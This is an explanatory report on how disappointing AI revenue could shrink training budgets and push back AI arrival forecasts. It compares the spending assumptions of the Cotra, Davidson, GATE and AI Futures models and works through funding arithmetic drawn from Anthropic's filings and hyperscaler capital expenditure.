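# How disappointing AI returns could cut training budgets, and what that means for AI timeline forecasts

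## How AI forecasts connect revenue, spending and arrival dates

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Many of these forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, although each forecaster picks a more exact milestone, such as the automation of a given share of jobs. The arrival date is when the forecaster expects AI to reach that milestone. To estimate it, forecasters often project compute, the amount of calculation used to build the most capable models. Compute costs money, so these forecasts depend on an assumption about spending. A common simplification is to let spending rise as AI succeeds but not fall when AI earns less than investors expected. If such falls are likely and large, forecasters who leave them out will predict dates that are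 too early.

### From money to capability and back to money

A developer such as Anthropic earns or raises money and spends it on compute, most of which it rents from data centre owners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) names compute, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive AI progress. It estimates that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of two to six each year. Forecasters often combine the two as effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

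The fivefold growth comes partly from cheaper hardware and partly from bigger budgets. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs each cost about $500 million in computing alone, and they expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

Capability then brings revenue, because a model that can do more of people's work is worth more to them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, driven by demand for help with coding, accounting and other tasks. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Anthropic told investors that its ability to build frontier models, the most capable of their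 day, depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

A model's capability predicts revenue less reliably than money predicts compute, because customers compare the model with its rivals. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered that slow for the company and blamed it partly on a period when competing models looked stronger.

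### Fixed spending and spending that responds

Forecasters can build this chain into a model in two ways. An exogenous spending path is a schedule that the modeller fixes in advance and that nothing inside the model can change. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use one to compare developers whose budgets grow with developers whose budgets stay constant. They write the leading developer's effective compute after *t* years as

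(*g*ᵢ × *g*ₐ × *g*ₕ)ᵗ × *C*₀

where *C*₀ is the starting amount, *g*ₐ is the yearly gain from algorithms and data, *g*ₕ is the yearly gain from cheaper hardware, and *g*ᵢ is the yearly growth in what the developer invests in training compute. Put *g*ᵢ at 3, and a budget of $1 billion becomes $3 billion after one year and $27 billion after three, whether customers flock to the product or abandon it. Fogelson and colleagues are open about the simplification. They note that exponential growth in compute can last only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost, and that so far it has.

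Endogenous spending is spending that a model calculates from its other quantities, such as output, revenue or beliefs. Suppose a developer puts half of each year's revenue into the next year's training budget, which funds training runs and research experiments. Revenue of $4 billion gives a budget of $2 billion. If the resulting AI raises revenue to $12 billion, the next budget is $6 billion, but if revenue reaches only $6 billion, it is $3 billion. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, has a similar feedback loop for a whole economy. Investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, output grows, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

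Returns are disappointing when they fall below what investors expected, which can happen even while revenue and capability are both rising. The developer with $6 billion of revenue has grown by half, and its training budget has grown with it. Backers who expected $12 billion will still be disappointed, and their next decision may depend on the $6 billion shortfall. To represent this, a model needs investors whose expectations can turn out wrong; making spending endogenous is not enough. In the baseline version of *GATE*, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight sets investment, so expectations are never wrong. An optional extension adds uncertainty and lets beliefs change with results.

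### How the link runs downward

A simple test in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) shows what investors need from a company that builds data centres. Each year its AI revenue should at least equal

capital expenditure ÷ useful life + operating costs + cost of capital × invested capital

where capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply. Take a company that has spent $100 billion on equipment it expects to last five years, with running costs of $15 billion a year and investors who want a 10% return. It needs $20 billion plus $15 billion plus $10 billion, or $45 billion a year. If the equipment proves useful for only four years, the bar rises to $50 billion. If investors then ask for 15%, it rises to $55 billion. Returns can disappoint, in other words, without a single customer leaving.

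The downside loop starts when a company's revenue falls short of the bar. The company then has reason to order less equipment, and investors have reason to lend it less or pay less for its shares. With less money, developers train smaller models than they had planned, or train them later. Progress slows, so their next products win fewer customers than they otherwise would have, and revenue falls short again.

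Budget cuts that reduce revenue lead to further cuts, but these can shrink each year until they fade away. If each dollar cut from one year's budget lowers the next year's by 50 cents through lost revenue, an initial cut of one dollar leads to cuts that add up to two dollars. The total grows without limit only if each dollar cut lowers the next year's budget by a dollar or more.

### Who pays for frontier compute

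Anthropic's accounts show a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute, enough to cover its current compute bill but not the computing it has ordered. Kahn put its commitments to buy cloud computing at at least $475 billion. Anthropic must pay much of that however little its customers use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

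Share sales fill part of the gap. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering in November 2026 and about $26.0 billion more from a private sale of shares to chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). The total is about seven times its revenue for the first half of the year. With the $131 billion that Mowshowitz estimates the company already had, its reserve would be around $250 billion. That would pay for eleven years of compute at the second-quarter rate, but for only about half of the cloud computing on order. A reserve this large could let a developer keep training through a year or two of bad sentiment. A developer that had to raise money from shareholders every year could not do so, because shareholders invest based on their expectations, which can change faster than customers switch suppliers.

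Hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies that build most data centres, own much of the equipment. They include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. They rent compute to AI developers, buy stakes in them and train their own models, and they can draw on profits from advertising, shopping and software. *AI投融资跟踪半月报* (姚 and 丁, 2026), a report from the Chinese broker Huachuang Securities, lists these four companies' capital expenditure plans for the year, totalling $720–740 billion. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes such spending as partly defensive, since a hyperscaler that holds back may lose cloud customers and its partnerships with AI developers. This spending depends less on what AI earns in any one year, so it dampens the downside loop.

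A company can spend more than its operations bring in only while its cash lasts. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion, and the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, 2026). Meta also spent more than its operating cash flow, by about $2 billion, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (*美科技巨头集体举债*, 2026).

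Borrowing covers much of the difference. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, counted about $99 billion of debt issued by Amazon during the year and about $80 billion by Alphabet. Microsoft, which had held off borrowing, sold $25 billion of bonds in early November. Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, concludes that the pace of building now depends in part on how much lenders are willing to lend. Shareholders have begun to object. Alphabet's shares fell 13% the day after it reported weak profit and negative free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure. Alphabet still told investors to expect capital expenditure above $300 billion in 2027, so shareholders' objections had not yet led it to cut its planned spending.

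### Why training is harder to finance than serving customers

Serving customers means running a finished model for people who pay to use it. The costs and income rise together and come at about the same time. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.28 billion in revenue, nearly seven times as much.

A developer pays for the computing used in training before it knows how good the model will be, and it learns only after release whether customers will pay more for the improvement. Rivals then shorten the time it has to earn the money back. Fogelson and colleagues point out that cheaper open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. The lead gained from a huge training run is temporary if customers need only a fixed standard of work, but it may remain valuable if they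 always want the best model available.

Lenders are reluctant to take such a risk. Brill finds that credit investors increasingly want completed projects, faster repayment and stronger collateral. A finished data centre with a long lease can offer all three, whereas a half-finished training run can offer almost none of this and leaves little to sell if the model turns out badly. Developers therefore have to fund training with shareholders' money and whatever revenue is left after the cost of serving their models.

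Research and development also accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to Bengio and colleagues. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that research and development took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third. A developer short of cash could save the most money by training less, but it would risk losing its customers to a rival that did not cut back.

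### If the revenue does not arrive

Bengio and colleagues describe investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as a bet on uncertain returns, at a time when many enterprises were struggling to adopt AI and consumers' trust in it was low on average. They write that if the investments fail to generate revenue, companies may sharply reduce spending on scaling. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially, which could limit progress, and further gains would depend more on algorithms.

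Compounding makes the difference large. Five years of fivefold growth multiply training compute by about 3,000. Five years of doubling multiply it by 32.

Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how likely this possibility is or how long a delay it would cause. But it appears in two of the four scenarios for 2030 that they present with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Among other causes, a significant drop in investment could stall progress in one scenario, and lower returns to investors could slow it in another. Anthropic's sales since they published in February 2026 make the picture of enterprises unable to use AI look dated. But spending commitments have also become enormous, so revenue that would once have delighted investors may now be too low to justify what they have paid.

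Better algorithms may also make up for less of a spending cut than they first appear to, because researchers need compute to test them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model in which investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, so a cut slows both. The model assumes that AI systems won't improve AI software so effectively that progress no longer needs more hardware. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as a bet on AI that improves itself, and if that plan succeeded, a smaller budget would slow progress less. Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree about how much automated research will speed up AI progress.

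Whether forecast dates are too early therefore depends on the answers to five questions. Do forecasters' models include the downside loop, in which weak revenue reduces spending and slows progress, or only the upward one? How does a revenue shortfall lead to a smaller training budget? How deep could the cut be, and how long could it last? How many years would it delay a given milestone? And do forecasters already allow for the risk in some other way, so that adding the loop would count it twice?

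## What the main forecasting models assume about spending

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020), Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023), Epoch AI's *GATE* and the *AI Futures Model* (2025) all use growth in compute to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, but they treat spending on that compute very differently. This section compares what determines spending in each model, whether spending can fall, and whether bad news about AI can make it fall.

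### A schedule with a ceiling

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, using the human brain as a guide, and then worked out when somebody could afford it. To find that date, she separately projected the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms, and the most that anyone would pay for a single training run. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) restates her best guess that spending on the largest run will double every two and a half years (about 32% growth a year) until it reaches 1% of US GDP, and then grow 3% a year, in line with the economy.

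This schedule puts the largest run at about $4 billion in 2030, which implies about $1 billion in 2025. The ceiling of 1% of US GDP was roughly $230 billion in the early 2020s, so spending would not reach it until the late 2040s. These figures have held up well for guesses made in 2020. Bengio and colleagues estimated $500 million for the largest runs early in 2026, which is within a factor of three of what the schedule implies.

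The spending ceiling has a limited effect in Cotra's model because hardware keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving after spending reaches it. Effective compute in the largest training run grows about 2.3-fold a year below the ceiling and about 1.8-fold a year at the ceiling. Davidson calculates that a 10,000-fold increase would take 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

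In Cotra's model, spending depends on the calendar year and never falls. The model doesn't include AI revenue, so returns can neither reduce spending nor bring training runs forward. Even if every AI company went bankrupt in 2030, the model would still assume a $5 billion training run in 2031.

### A surge once investors notice

Davidson kept Cotra's basic method and added a model of the economy. His milestone is AGI, which he defines as AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks. He mainly wanted to estimate how long the world would take to get there from AI that could automate 20% of those tasks. In the summary published by the funder Open Philanthropy, he splits growth in effective compute into better algorithms, cheaper hardware and higher spending, much the same three parts that Fogelson and colleagues use.

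In Davidson's model, spending follows one rule before investors "wake up" to what AI could be worth and another afterwards. Under the first rule, his central case has the largest training run costing about $4 billion in 2030, as in Cotra's schedule, with spending then growing only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Davidson expected governments, technology companies and armed forces to wake up well before AGI, when they saw that AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. He thought impressive demonstrations would probably persuade them before AI had earned that money. The simulation switches to the second rule when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive work.

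After that, spending on the largest run grows at an instantaneous rate of about 97%, which multiplies it by 2.6 every year. Davidson gets this figure by adding 22% growth in the world's total supply of AI compute to 75% growth in the share of it that goes to the largest run. (Elsewhere in the report he guesses that the share grows at 110%.) The share can grow by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before it reaches its limit, and spending then grows at 22%, or about 25% a year. Growth in research spending also speeds up, from 5% to 17% for hardware and from 20% to 25% for software.

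If investors wake up in 2030 and the share has room to grow tenfold, the surge lasts about three years and raises the cost of the largest training run from $4 billion to about $80 billion. On Cotra's schedule, the cost would reach about $9 billion over the same period.

The 22% is an estimate of how fast factories can expand, not of how much investors will put in. Davidson looked at the recent growth of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, how fast countries raised munitions output in the Second World War, and how long it takes to build a chip factory. He took a plausible range from each and averaged the midpoints. He describes such numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He reasoned that after the wake-up buyers would want more chips than anyone could make, so growth would be limited by manufacturing rather than by willingness to pay. A weak year for AI revenue therefore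 wouldn't change the estimate.

Davidson's model allows more spending than Cotra's. It caps spending on AI compute at 10% of world output and lets the largest training run use about 10% of that compute, so a single run could cost about 1% of world output, compared with a limit of about 0.25% in Cotra's model. Davidson's model usually reaches AGI before spending hits the 10% cap.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of Davidson's model, classifies it as an endogenous growth model. That label fits output and technology better than spending, because Davidson chose the spending growth rates before and after the wake-up. The model calculates when the switch happens and how much automation adds to GDP, and so to spending. This is enough to create an upward loop in which more compute automates more tasks, automation enlarges the economy and speeds up research, and a larger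 economy spends more on compute.

In Davidson's model, slow progress can delay investors' wake-up, but disappointing returns can't reverse it. If the $80 billion run produced an AI system that earned half of what its backers expected, spending on training runs would still grow by 25% a year. Davidson has acknowledged that leaving out companies' incentives to invest is a significant weakness. He conceded that AI companies might fail to capture the value they create and might then be unable to raise the money for runs much above $5 billion.

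With the same estimates of how much compute AGI needs, Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 and Cotra's gives 2053. Davidson's model assumes higher spending, but that explains only part of the ten-year difference. The rest comes from AI speeding up research and from the possibility of running enormous numbers of AI systems once they exist.

### A planner who knows the future

Epoch did what Davidson had not and made investment a decision. *GATE*'s imaginary planner runs the world economy for the benefit of a representative household. Each year the planner divides output among five uses:

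consumption + compute hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

The planner also divides the available compute between training better models and running existing ones. It tries to maximize the household's total satisfaction from consumption over all future years. Later years count for less, with satisfaction next year worth by default about 95% of the same satisfaction today. Spending on AI is therefore worthwhile whenever the extra consumption it eventually brings outweighs the consumption given up now.

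Left to itself, a planner like this would buy all the chips it wanted at once. Epoch prevents that with adjustment costs, which make hardware dearer the faster the planner tries to expand the stock. If the planner wants hardware worth *I* at normal prices, it must pay

(*Q* ÷ (*χ* × *a* × *H*)) × ((1 + *a* × *I* × *H* ÷ *Q*)^*χ* − 1)

where *Q* is the compute stock, *H* is the compute that a dollar buys, *a* is the time over which the stock can expand without much strain, and *χ* controls how steeply costs climb. Epoch's defaults are two years for *a* and 4 for *χ*. With these values, adding half as much compute as the world already has within a year costs 3.75 times the normal price. Adding as much as the world already has costs ten times the normal price.

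Hardware also wears out. By default, the compute stock depreciates at a rate of about 30% a year, so the planner has to keep buying hardware to maintain it. If the planner stopped buying, the stock would shrink by about a quarter in the first year. AI would still be able to do the same tasks, though, because the model bases this on the compute used in the largest training run so far, which can't decrease.

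According to Epoch's summary of *GATE*, the planner in the default run immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, even with adjustment costs. That is about 27 times the combined capital expenditure that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan for 2026. Epoch calls this result unrealistic and advises against reading the model's output as precise predictions.

Most of the spending comes before AI produces much of value, because the planner knows that the later gains will repay it. A data centre company whose revenue fell far short of its costs would alarm its lenders, but the planner has perfect foresight and would have expected the same shortfall, even if it lasted for years.

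In this baseline version, the planner can invest any amount from zero to the whole of output, and it could cut investment once further automation would add little benefit. But it would have known about the cut from the start, so an unlucky year can't cause one.

In principle, the model's upward loop also works in reverse, since an economy that produced less would have less to spend on compute. But the model leaves out the surprise that would trigger a spending cut and the people who would make it. Epoch lists the lack of competing firms, prices and interest rates among the model's limitations. Without prices, it can't represent a price war that keeps a developer from making money on a capable AI system, and without interest rates it can't represent a credit squeeze.

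In an optional extension, Epoch makes the planner underestimate, rather than overestimate, what research will achieve. The planner therefore invests less, which imitates real companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research. Epoch solves for the investment plan once and then holds it fixed, so the planner does not revise it when research turns out better than expected.

### A planner with doubts

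Another extension comes much closer to the downside loop because it lets the planner doubt whether AI will ever automate everything. In the baseline, the share of tasks that AI can automate stays flat until training compute passes a threshold. It then rises by an equal amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute until it reaches 100%. With the extension, the planner considers several possible curves that start out the same. Some then level off, perhaps at 40% or 70% of tasks, while one continues to 100%.

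The planner starts with a probability *G* for each curve and revises it by comparing the curves with what AI has managed so far. For a curve *f*ᵢ that still fits the observations, the new probability is

*G*(*f*ᵢ) ÷ the sum of *G*(*f*ⱼ) over every curve *f*ⱼ that still fits

and for a curve that does not fit, it is zero. The planner discards the curves that the evidence contradicts and scales up the others until they add to one. It then chooses the investment that gives the best expected result under the beliefs that remain, allowing for what it may learn later.

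Suppose the planner gives a 30% chance to a curve that levels off at 40% of tasks, a 30% chance to one that levels off at 70%, and a 40% chance to full automation. Until AI has automated 40% of tasks, the curves are identical, so the planner learns nothing about which is right. When a larger model takes automation past 40%, the planner rules out the lowest curve. The chance of full automation rises to 57% (40 ÷ 70), and the chance of stopping at 70% rises to 43%. Once automation passes 70%, the planner is certain of full automation.

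The planner in this example grows steadily more confident in full automation, and would do so with other numbers too, because Epoch requires the true curve to be the one that reaches 100%. That curve always fits the evidence, so the planner never discards it. Each time another curve drops out, the sum in the formula gets smaller and the probability of full automation gets larger. That probability may take a long time to rise, but no evidence the planner sees can lower it.

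*GATE* presents the extension as a way to explore how surprise breakthroughs "(or disappointments)" redirect investment, but its updating rule allows only for breakthroughs. Investors could be disappointed only if they gave some weight to a curve more optimistic than the true one and the evidence then ruled it out, and every alternative that Epoch permits is more pessimistic. *GATE* explains that the aim is to study what happens to the economy on the way to AGI, and notes that a curve which departed early from the true one would soon be ruled out anyway. Both reasons make sense for that purpose, but the restriction excludes the possibility that AI reaches full automation but needs much more compute than investors had expected, which is probably the kind of disappointment that matters most for arrival dates.

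A planner that doubts AI and dislikes risk will still hold back some of the huge early investment until it knows more, and Epoch expects spending to be lower or later than under perfect foresight. Because the planner learns only by training larger models, a very doubtful one could invest so little that the evidence in AI's favour would take decades to appear. The planner has this doubt from the start, rather than developing it in response to anything that happens to AI along the way.

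Epoch's formula could account for disappointing results if Epoch only relaxed its restriction on which curve can be true. Suppose the true curve is the one that levels off at 40% automation, and the planner's starting beliefs are the same. The planner trains a model large enough to go beyond 40%, finds that it automates nothing more, and discards both of the higher curves. The probability it assigns to full automation drops from 40% to zero in one step, which removes most of the reason for expanding the compute stock.

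Even that fix would account only for disappointment about AI's capabilities, not its earnings. In *GATE*, every task that AI automates adds to output and the household receives the benefit, so the model cannot represent capable AI that earns disappointing returns.

### Compute growth as an input

The *AI Futures Model* starts from what AI systems can do rather than from the human brain. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The *AI Futures Model* extends METR's trend for coding tasks and relies on a guess about what horizon would correspond to its first milestone, an automated coder that could replace all the coders at a leading AI project. The later milestones are AI that automates research judgement and then superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the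 best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Extending the trend in a straight line assumes that its causes continue unchanged, and the authors do not believe they will. AI will speed up AI research, which bends the trend upward, but growth in compute, labour and data will eventually slow, which bends it downward. The authors see "a significant chance that growth rates will slow in the near future" as the industry runs into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy.

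Investment is on that list, so the paper does cover the risk that money runs short. But the model takes compute growth as an input. It does not calculate a developer's income, and the paper explicitly excludes the automation of the wider economy, from which much of that income would have to come. In the model, a developer's compute therefore doesn't fall when its AI sells badly or rise when it sells well.

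The model has a strong feedback loop in research, but not in funding. Better AI writes more code and chooses better experiments, which leads to better AI. In most of the model's simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI. Funding still matters, because a shortage of compute for experiments can hold a developer back however much AI labour it has. In some simulations the self-improvement fizzles out, and the developer needs more compute to get from an AI that can do all AI research to superintelligence. A funding cut would slow progress most in those simulations.

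When the model came out, most attention went to its forecast for full automation of coding, which was around three to five years later than in the group's previous model. The model's treatment of compute had little to do with this change. The group, which added clarifications about its changing forecasts in January 2026, attributes most of the shift to a better account of how AI speeds up AI research. One author then moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of data shortages and possible mistakes in the model.

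The forecast also gives some weight to a much cruder method that extrapolates revenue directly. It starts from a late 2025 estimate that frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and extends that trend until revenue reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The trend implied combined revenue of $50 billion to $60 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic alone was earning at an annual rate of about $67 billion. A revenue shortfall would show up immediately as a point below the trend, but the method doesn't model spending, so it can't show any resulting cut.

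### Slowdowns by hand and slowdowns with a cause

A forecaster who worries about funding can assume slower growth, as the *AI Futures Model* does for a mixture of reasons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker likewise start from a slowdown in compute and calculate its effects. This approach allows for years of lower spending, but it differs from modelling the downside loop, even when both give the same compute in a bad year.

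Two forecasters might both expect training compute to grow fivefold a year until 2028 but make different assumptions about what follows. The first assumes that compute doubles each year after that. The second assumes that fivefold growth continues unless revenue disappoints, which has a one-in-four chance of happening and would slow growth to a doubling each year. After three more years, compute is eight times its 2028 level in all of the first forecaster's simulations and a quarter of the second's, and 125 times that level in the rest. Compared with a forecast of uninterrupted fivefold growth, the first forecaster's median arrival date is years later. The second's may barely move, but a very late arrival becomes considerably more likely.

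The two forecasters would also respond differently if AI revenue collapsed in 2027. The second has a rule for updating the forecast, which readers can also apply without asking its author. The first has already included a slowdown and can't tell whether this is the one they assumed or a reason to add another.

A slowdown written in by hand also goes no further than its author specifies. In the downside loop, one cut leads to another. An author could estimate the total of these cuts and enter it at the start, but would need to know in advance how strongly each budget depends on the revenue before it, which is what the loop is meant to work out.

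### Do most models have only the upward loop?

None of these four models lets poor returns reduce spending. But the criticism that most models include only the upward half of the loop between AI's earnings and spending applies to just two of them. It fits Davidson's model well, because success can raise spending there but failure can't lower it. It fits *GATE* less directly. Output and investment can rise or fall in that model, but the planner either foresees everything or learns only encouraging things about AI's potential. Cotra's report and the *AI Futures Model* have no loop between AI's earnings and spending at all.

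A model that includes spending booms but not busts tends to give dates that are too early, other things being equal, and adding busts would make them later. A model with no feedback from AI returns to spending leaves out both. Its fixed spending path might be too fast if returns disappoint investors and too slow if they exceed expectations, so adding only busts would also make that model one-sided.

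So far, investor enthusiasm has outweighed disappointment. The *AI Futures Model* reports that compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected. His model originally gave 2040 for AGI with his chosen settings, and with the newer data it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Leaving out the possibility that disappointing returns reduce investment has therefore not yet made Davidson's inputs too optimistic, though boom years can't show how a model would perform in a bust.

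| Model | What determines spending | Can it fall? | Can bad news make it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | The calendar: doubles every 2.5 years up to 1% of US GDP, then grows 3% a year | No, but growth slows at the ceiling | No. The model has no AI revenue |
| Davidson (2023) | Growth rates that Davidson chose, with a surge once investors notice AI's value | No, but growth slows after the surge | No. Slow progress can only postpone the surge |
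| *GATE*, baseline | A planner with perfect foresight, subject to adjustment costs | Yes, if the planner always intended it | No. Nothing surprises the planner |
| *GATE* with uncertainty | A planner weighing several automation curves | Yes | No. Evidence only raises confidence in full automation |
| *AI Futures Model* (2025) | No spending decision: the authors supply compute growth | Compute growth can slow | No. A slowdown has to be written in by hand |

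## How weak revenue reduces the next budget

To let poor returns reduce spending, a model needs a rule that turns disappointing revenue into a smaller budget. Part of that rule is accounting, because a company can spend only what it earns, raises or has saved:

spending ≤ operating cash + new equity + new debt + reserves

Operating cash is what customers pay, minus the cost of serving them and running the company. For an AI developer, it makes sense to calculate this before subtracting training costs, since the aim is to see how much is available for training. New equity is money from selling new shares, new debt is money from loans and bonds, and reserves are cash left over from earlier years. Together, these four sources limit how much a company can spend on training, though it can choose to spend less.

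Only cash counts towards the limit, and cash can differ greatly from profit. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 under standard accounting rules. Most of the loss came from notes that investors could convert into shares, because the notes became a larger liability as the shares gained value. Over the same six months, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash after the cost of rented compute, and it spent only $482 million on equipment, so its customers had in effect covered its whole training budget.

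### From a missed target to a smaller budget

A revenue shortfall directly reduces operating cash. It also reduces new equity and debt, because investors and lenders decide how much to provide based on what they expect the company to earn later.

Suppose a developer expects revenue of $100 billion this year and $200 billion next year. Serving customers and running the company will cost $40 billion, which leaves $60 billion of operating cash. Investors value the company at five times next year's expected revenue, or $1 trillion, and will buy new shares worth 5% of that. Lenders will provide a tenth of next year's expected revenue. With $10 billion from reserves, the developer can spend

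60 + 50 + 20 + 10 = $140 billion

Revenue then comes in at $80 billion. Costs fall to $35 billion because there is less work to do for customers, so operating cash is $45 billion. Everyone now expects $120 billion next year instead of $200 billion. If investors and lenders keep to the same rules, the limit becomes

45 + 30 + 12 + 10 = $97 billion

A 20% revenue shortfall has lowered the limit by 31%, or $43 billion. Of that, $15 billion is money customers did not pay and $28 billion is money investors and lenders no longer want to provide. The real effect could be larger, since investors who have lost confidence in a company's growth usually also pay a lower multiple of its revenue. But a developer with another $43 billion in reserve could spend it and keep to the original plan for a year.

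### Investment follows expected growth

Even a company with plenty of cash has reason to order less equipment when it expects slower sales growth. A company buys equipment mainly to handle additional sales, so its investment depends more on how fast it expects sales to grow than on how large they already are. Economists call this the investment accelerator.

A hypothetical company wants $2 of compute for every dollar of revenue it expects next year, and a fifth of its compute wears out each year. If its revenue is $100 and its compute stock is worth $200, it needs to spend $40 on replacements to keep that stock from shrinking.

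| Expected growth | Expected revenue | Compute wanted | Expansion | Replacement | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| 30% | 130 | 260 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| None | 100 | 200 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the company lowers its growth forecast from 100% to 30%, it cuts investment by 58% even though it still expects revenue to rise. The calculation behind the table is

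investment = compute per dollar of revenue × revenue × (expected growth + share that wears out)

so replacement softens the fall. With equipment that never wore out, the same change of forecast would cut investment by 70%, from 200 to 60.

In the table, the company lowers its growth forecast before it buys anything. A company that has already bought compute for growth that doesn't come has to cut much further. Suppose it expects revenue to double from 100, invests 240 and ends up with a compute stock of 400, but revenue reaches only 130. It now expects another 30% growth, to 169, for which it needs compute of 338. After a year's wear it still has 320, so it buys 18, which is over 90% less than it invested the year before, even though revenue grew by 30%.

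The fall is also short. If revenue does reach 169 and the company again expects 30% growth, it invests 169 the following year. Its compute stock dips from 400 to 338 and then passes its old peak. Purchases can almost stop for a year while the company keeps most of its compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler link between revenue and investment. It describes AI progress as a set of feedback loops, including one in which revenue pays for compute, compute improves AI, and better AI raises revenue. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The paper sets the elasticity between revenue and new compute at one, so 1% less revenue means 1% less added to the compute stock.

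In the accelerator example, investment responds more than one-for-one to expected revenue. Lowering expected revenue by 1% reduces investment by 1.7% when the company expects its revenue to double, 2.6% when it expects 30% growth, and 5% when it expects no growth. Cunningham and colleagues use the one-for-one link to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself. If companies invest as in the example, that link would understate the effect of a revenue surprise, particularly on a company whose growth had already slowed.

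The accelerator principle describes spending on compute for serving customers better than spending on compute for training models. Serving more customers takes more chips, in a fairly predictable ratio. Training has no such ratio, and a developer whose product has fallen behind may want to train more to catch up, but it can do so only if its budget allows.

### Why companies cut faster than they expand

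Developers have to order compute before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this risk to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he gave Anthropic's revenue as $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At that pace, it would reach about $1 trillion by 2027. Reserving or building a data centre takes one to two years, so Amodei had to decide almost at once whether to order enough compute for that much revenue.

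*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue was only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Revenue growth of fivefold a year instead of tenfold would also bankrupt the company, because revenue would be about $250 billion, $750 billion less than the compute bill.

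Amodei's example is so stark because the company commits all of its expected revenue to compute. The $200 billion gap has to come from reserves, or from investors and lenders who have just seen the company miss its target by a fifth. A company that had committed $600 billion would survive the same miss, but the money left over would fall from $400 billion to $200 billion. In general,

percentage fall in what is left over = percentage miss ÷ (1 − share of expected revenue committed)

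If a company has committed 60% of its expected revenue, a 20% revenue shortfall halves the amount left over, and if it has committed 80%, the same shortfall leaves nothing. The next training budget has to come from what is left unless somebody else pays for it.

Amodei chose to order less compute than tenfold growth would require, at the risk of turning customers away. Even so, by October Anthropic had contracts worth $630 billion by Tully's count, 70% of which it could not cancel. Forlini put the maximum at $567 billion, and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Contracts like these delay a cut and concentrate it on the spending the company can still change. If 70% of a budget is fixed, cutting the total by 15% means halving the other 30%.

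If a company has bought too much and can't get its money back by selling the excess, it has good reason to hesitate before buying more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that when a purchase is irreversible and the buyer can wait for news, an expected profit isn't enough to justify buying now.

Suppose some equipment costs 100 and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 180 or 60 to a company. Buying it today brings an average profit of 20. If the company waits a year and buys only if the equipment proves to be worth 180, it makes 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 40, so waiting is better. But if it could resell the equipment for 100 in the bad case, buying today would also bring an average of 40, and waiting would have no advantage.

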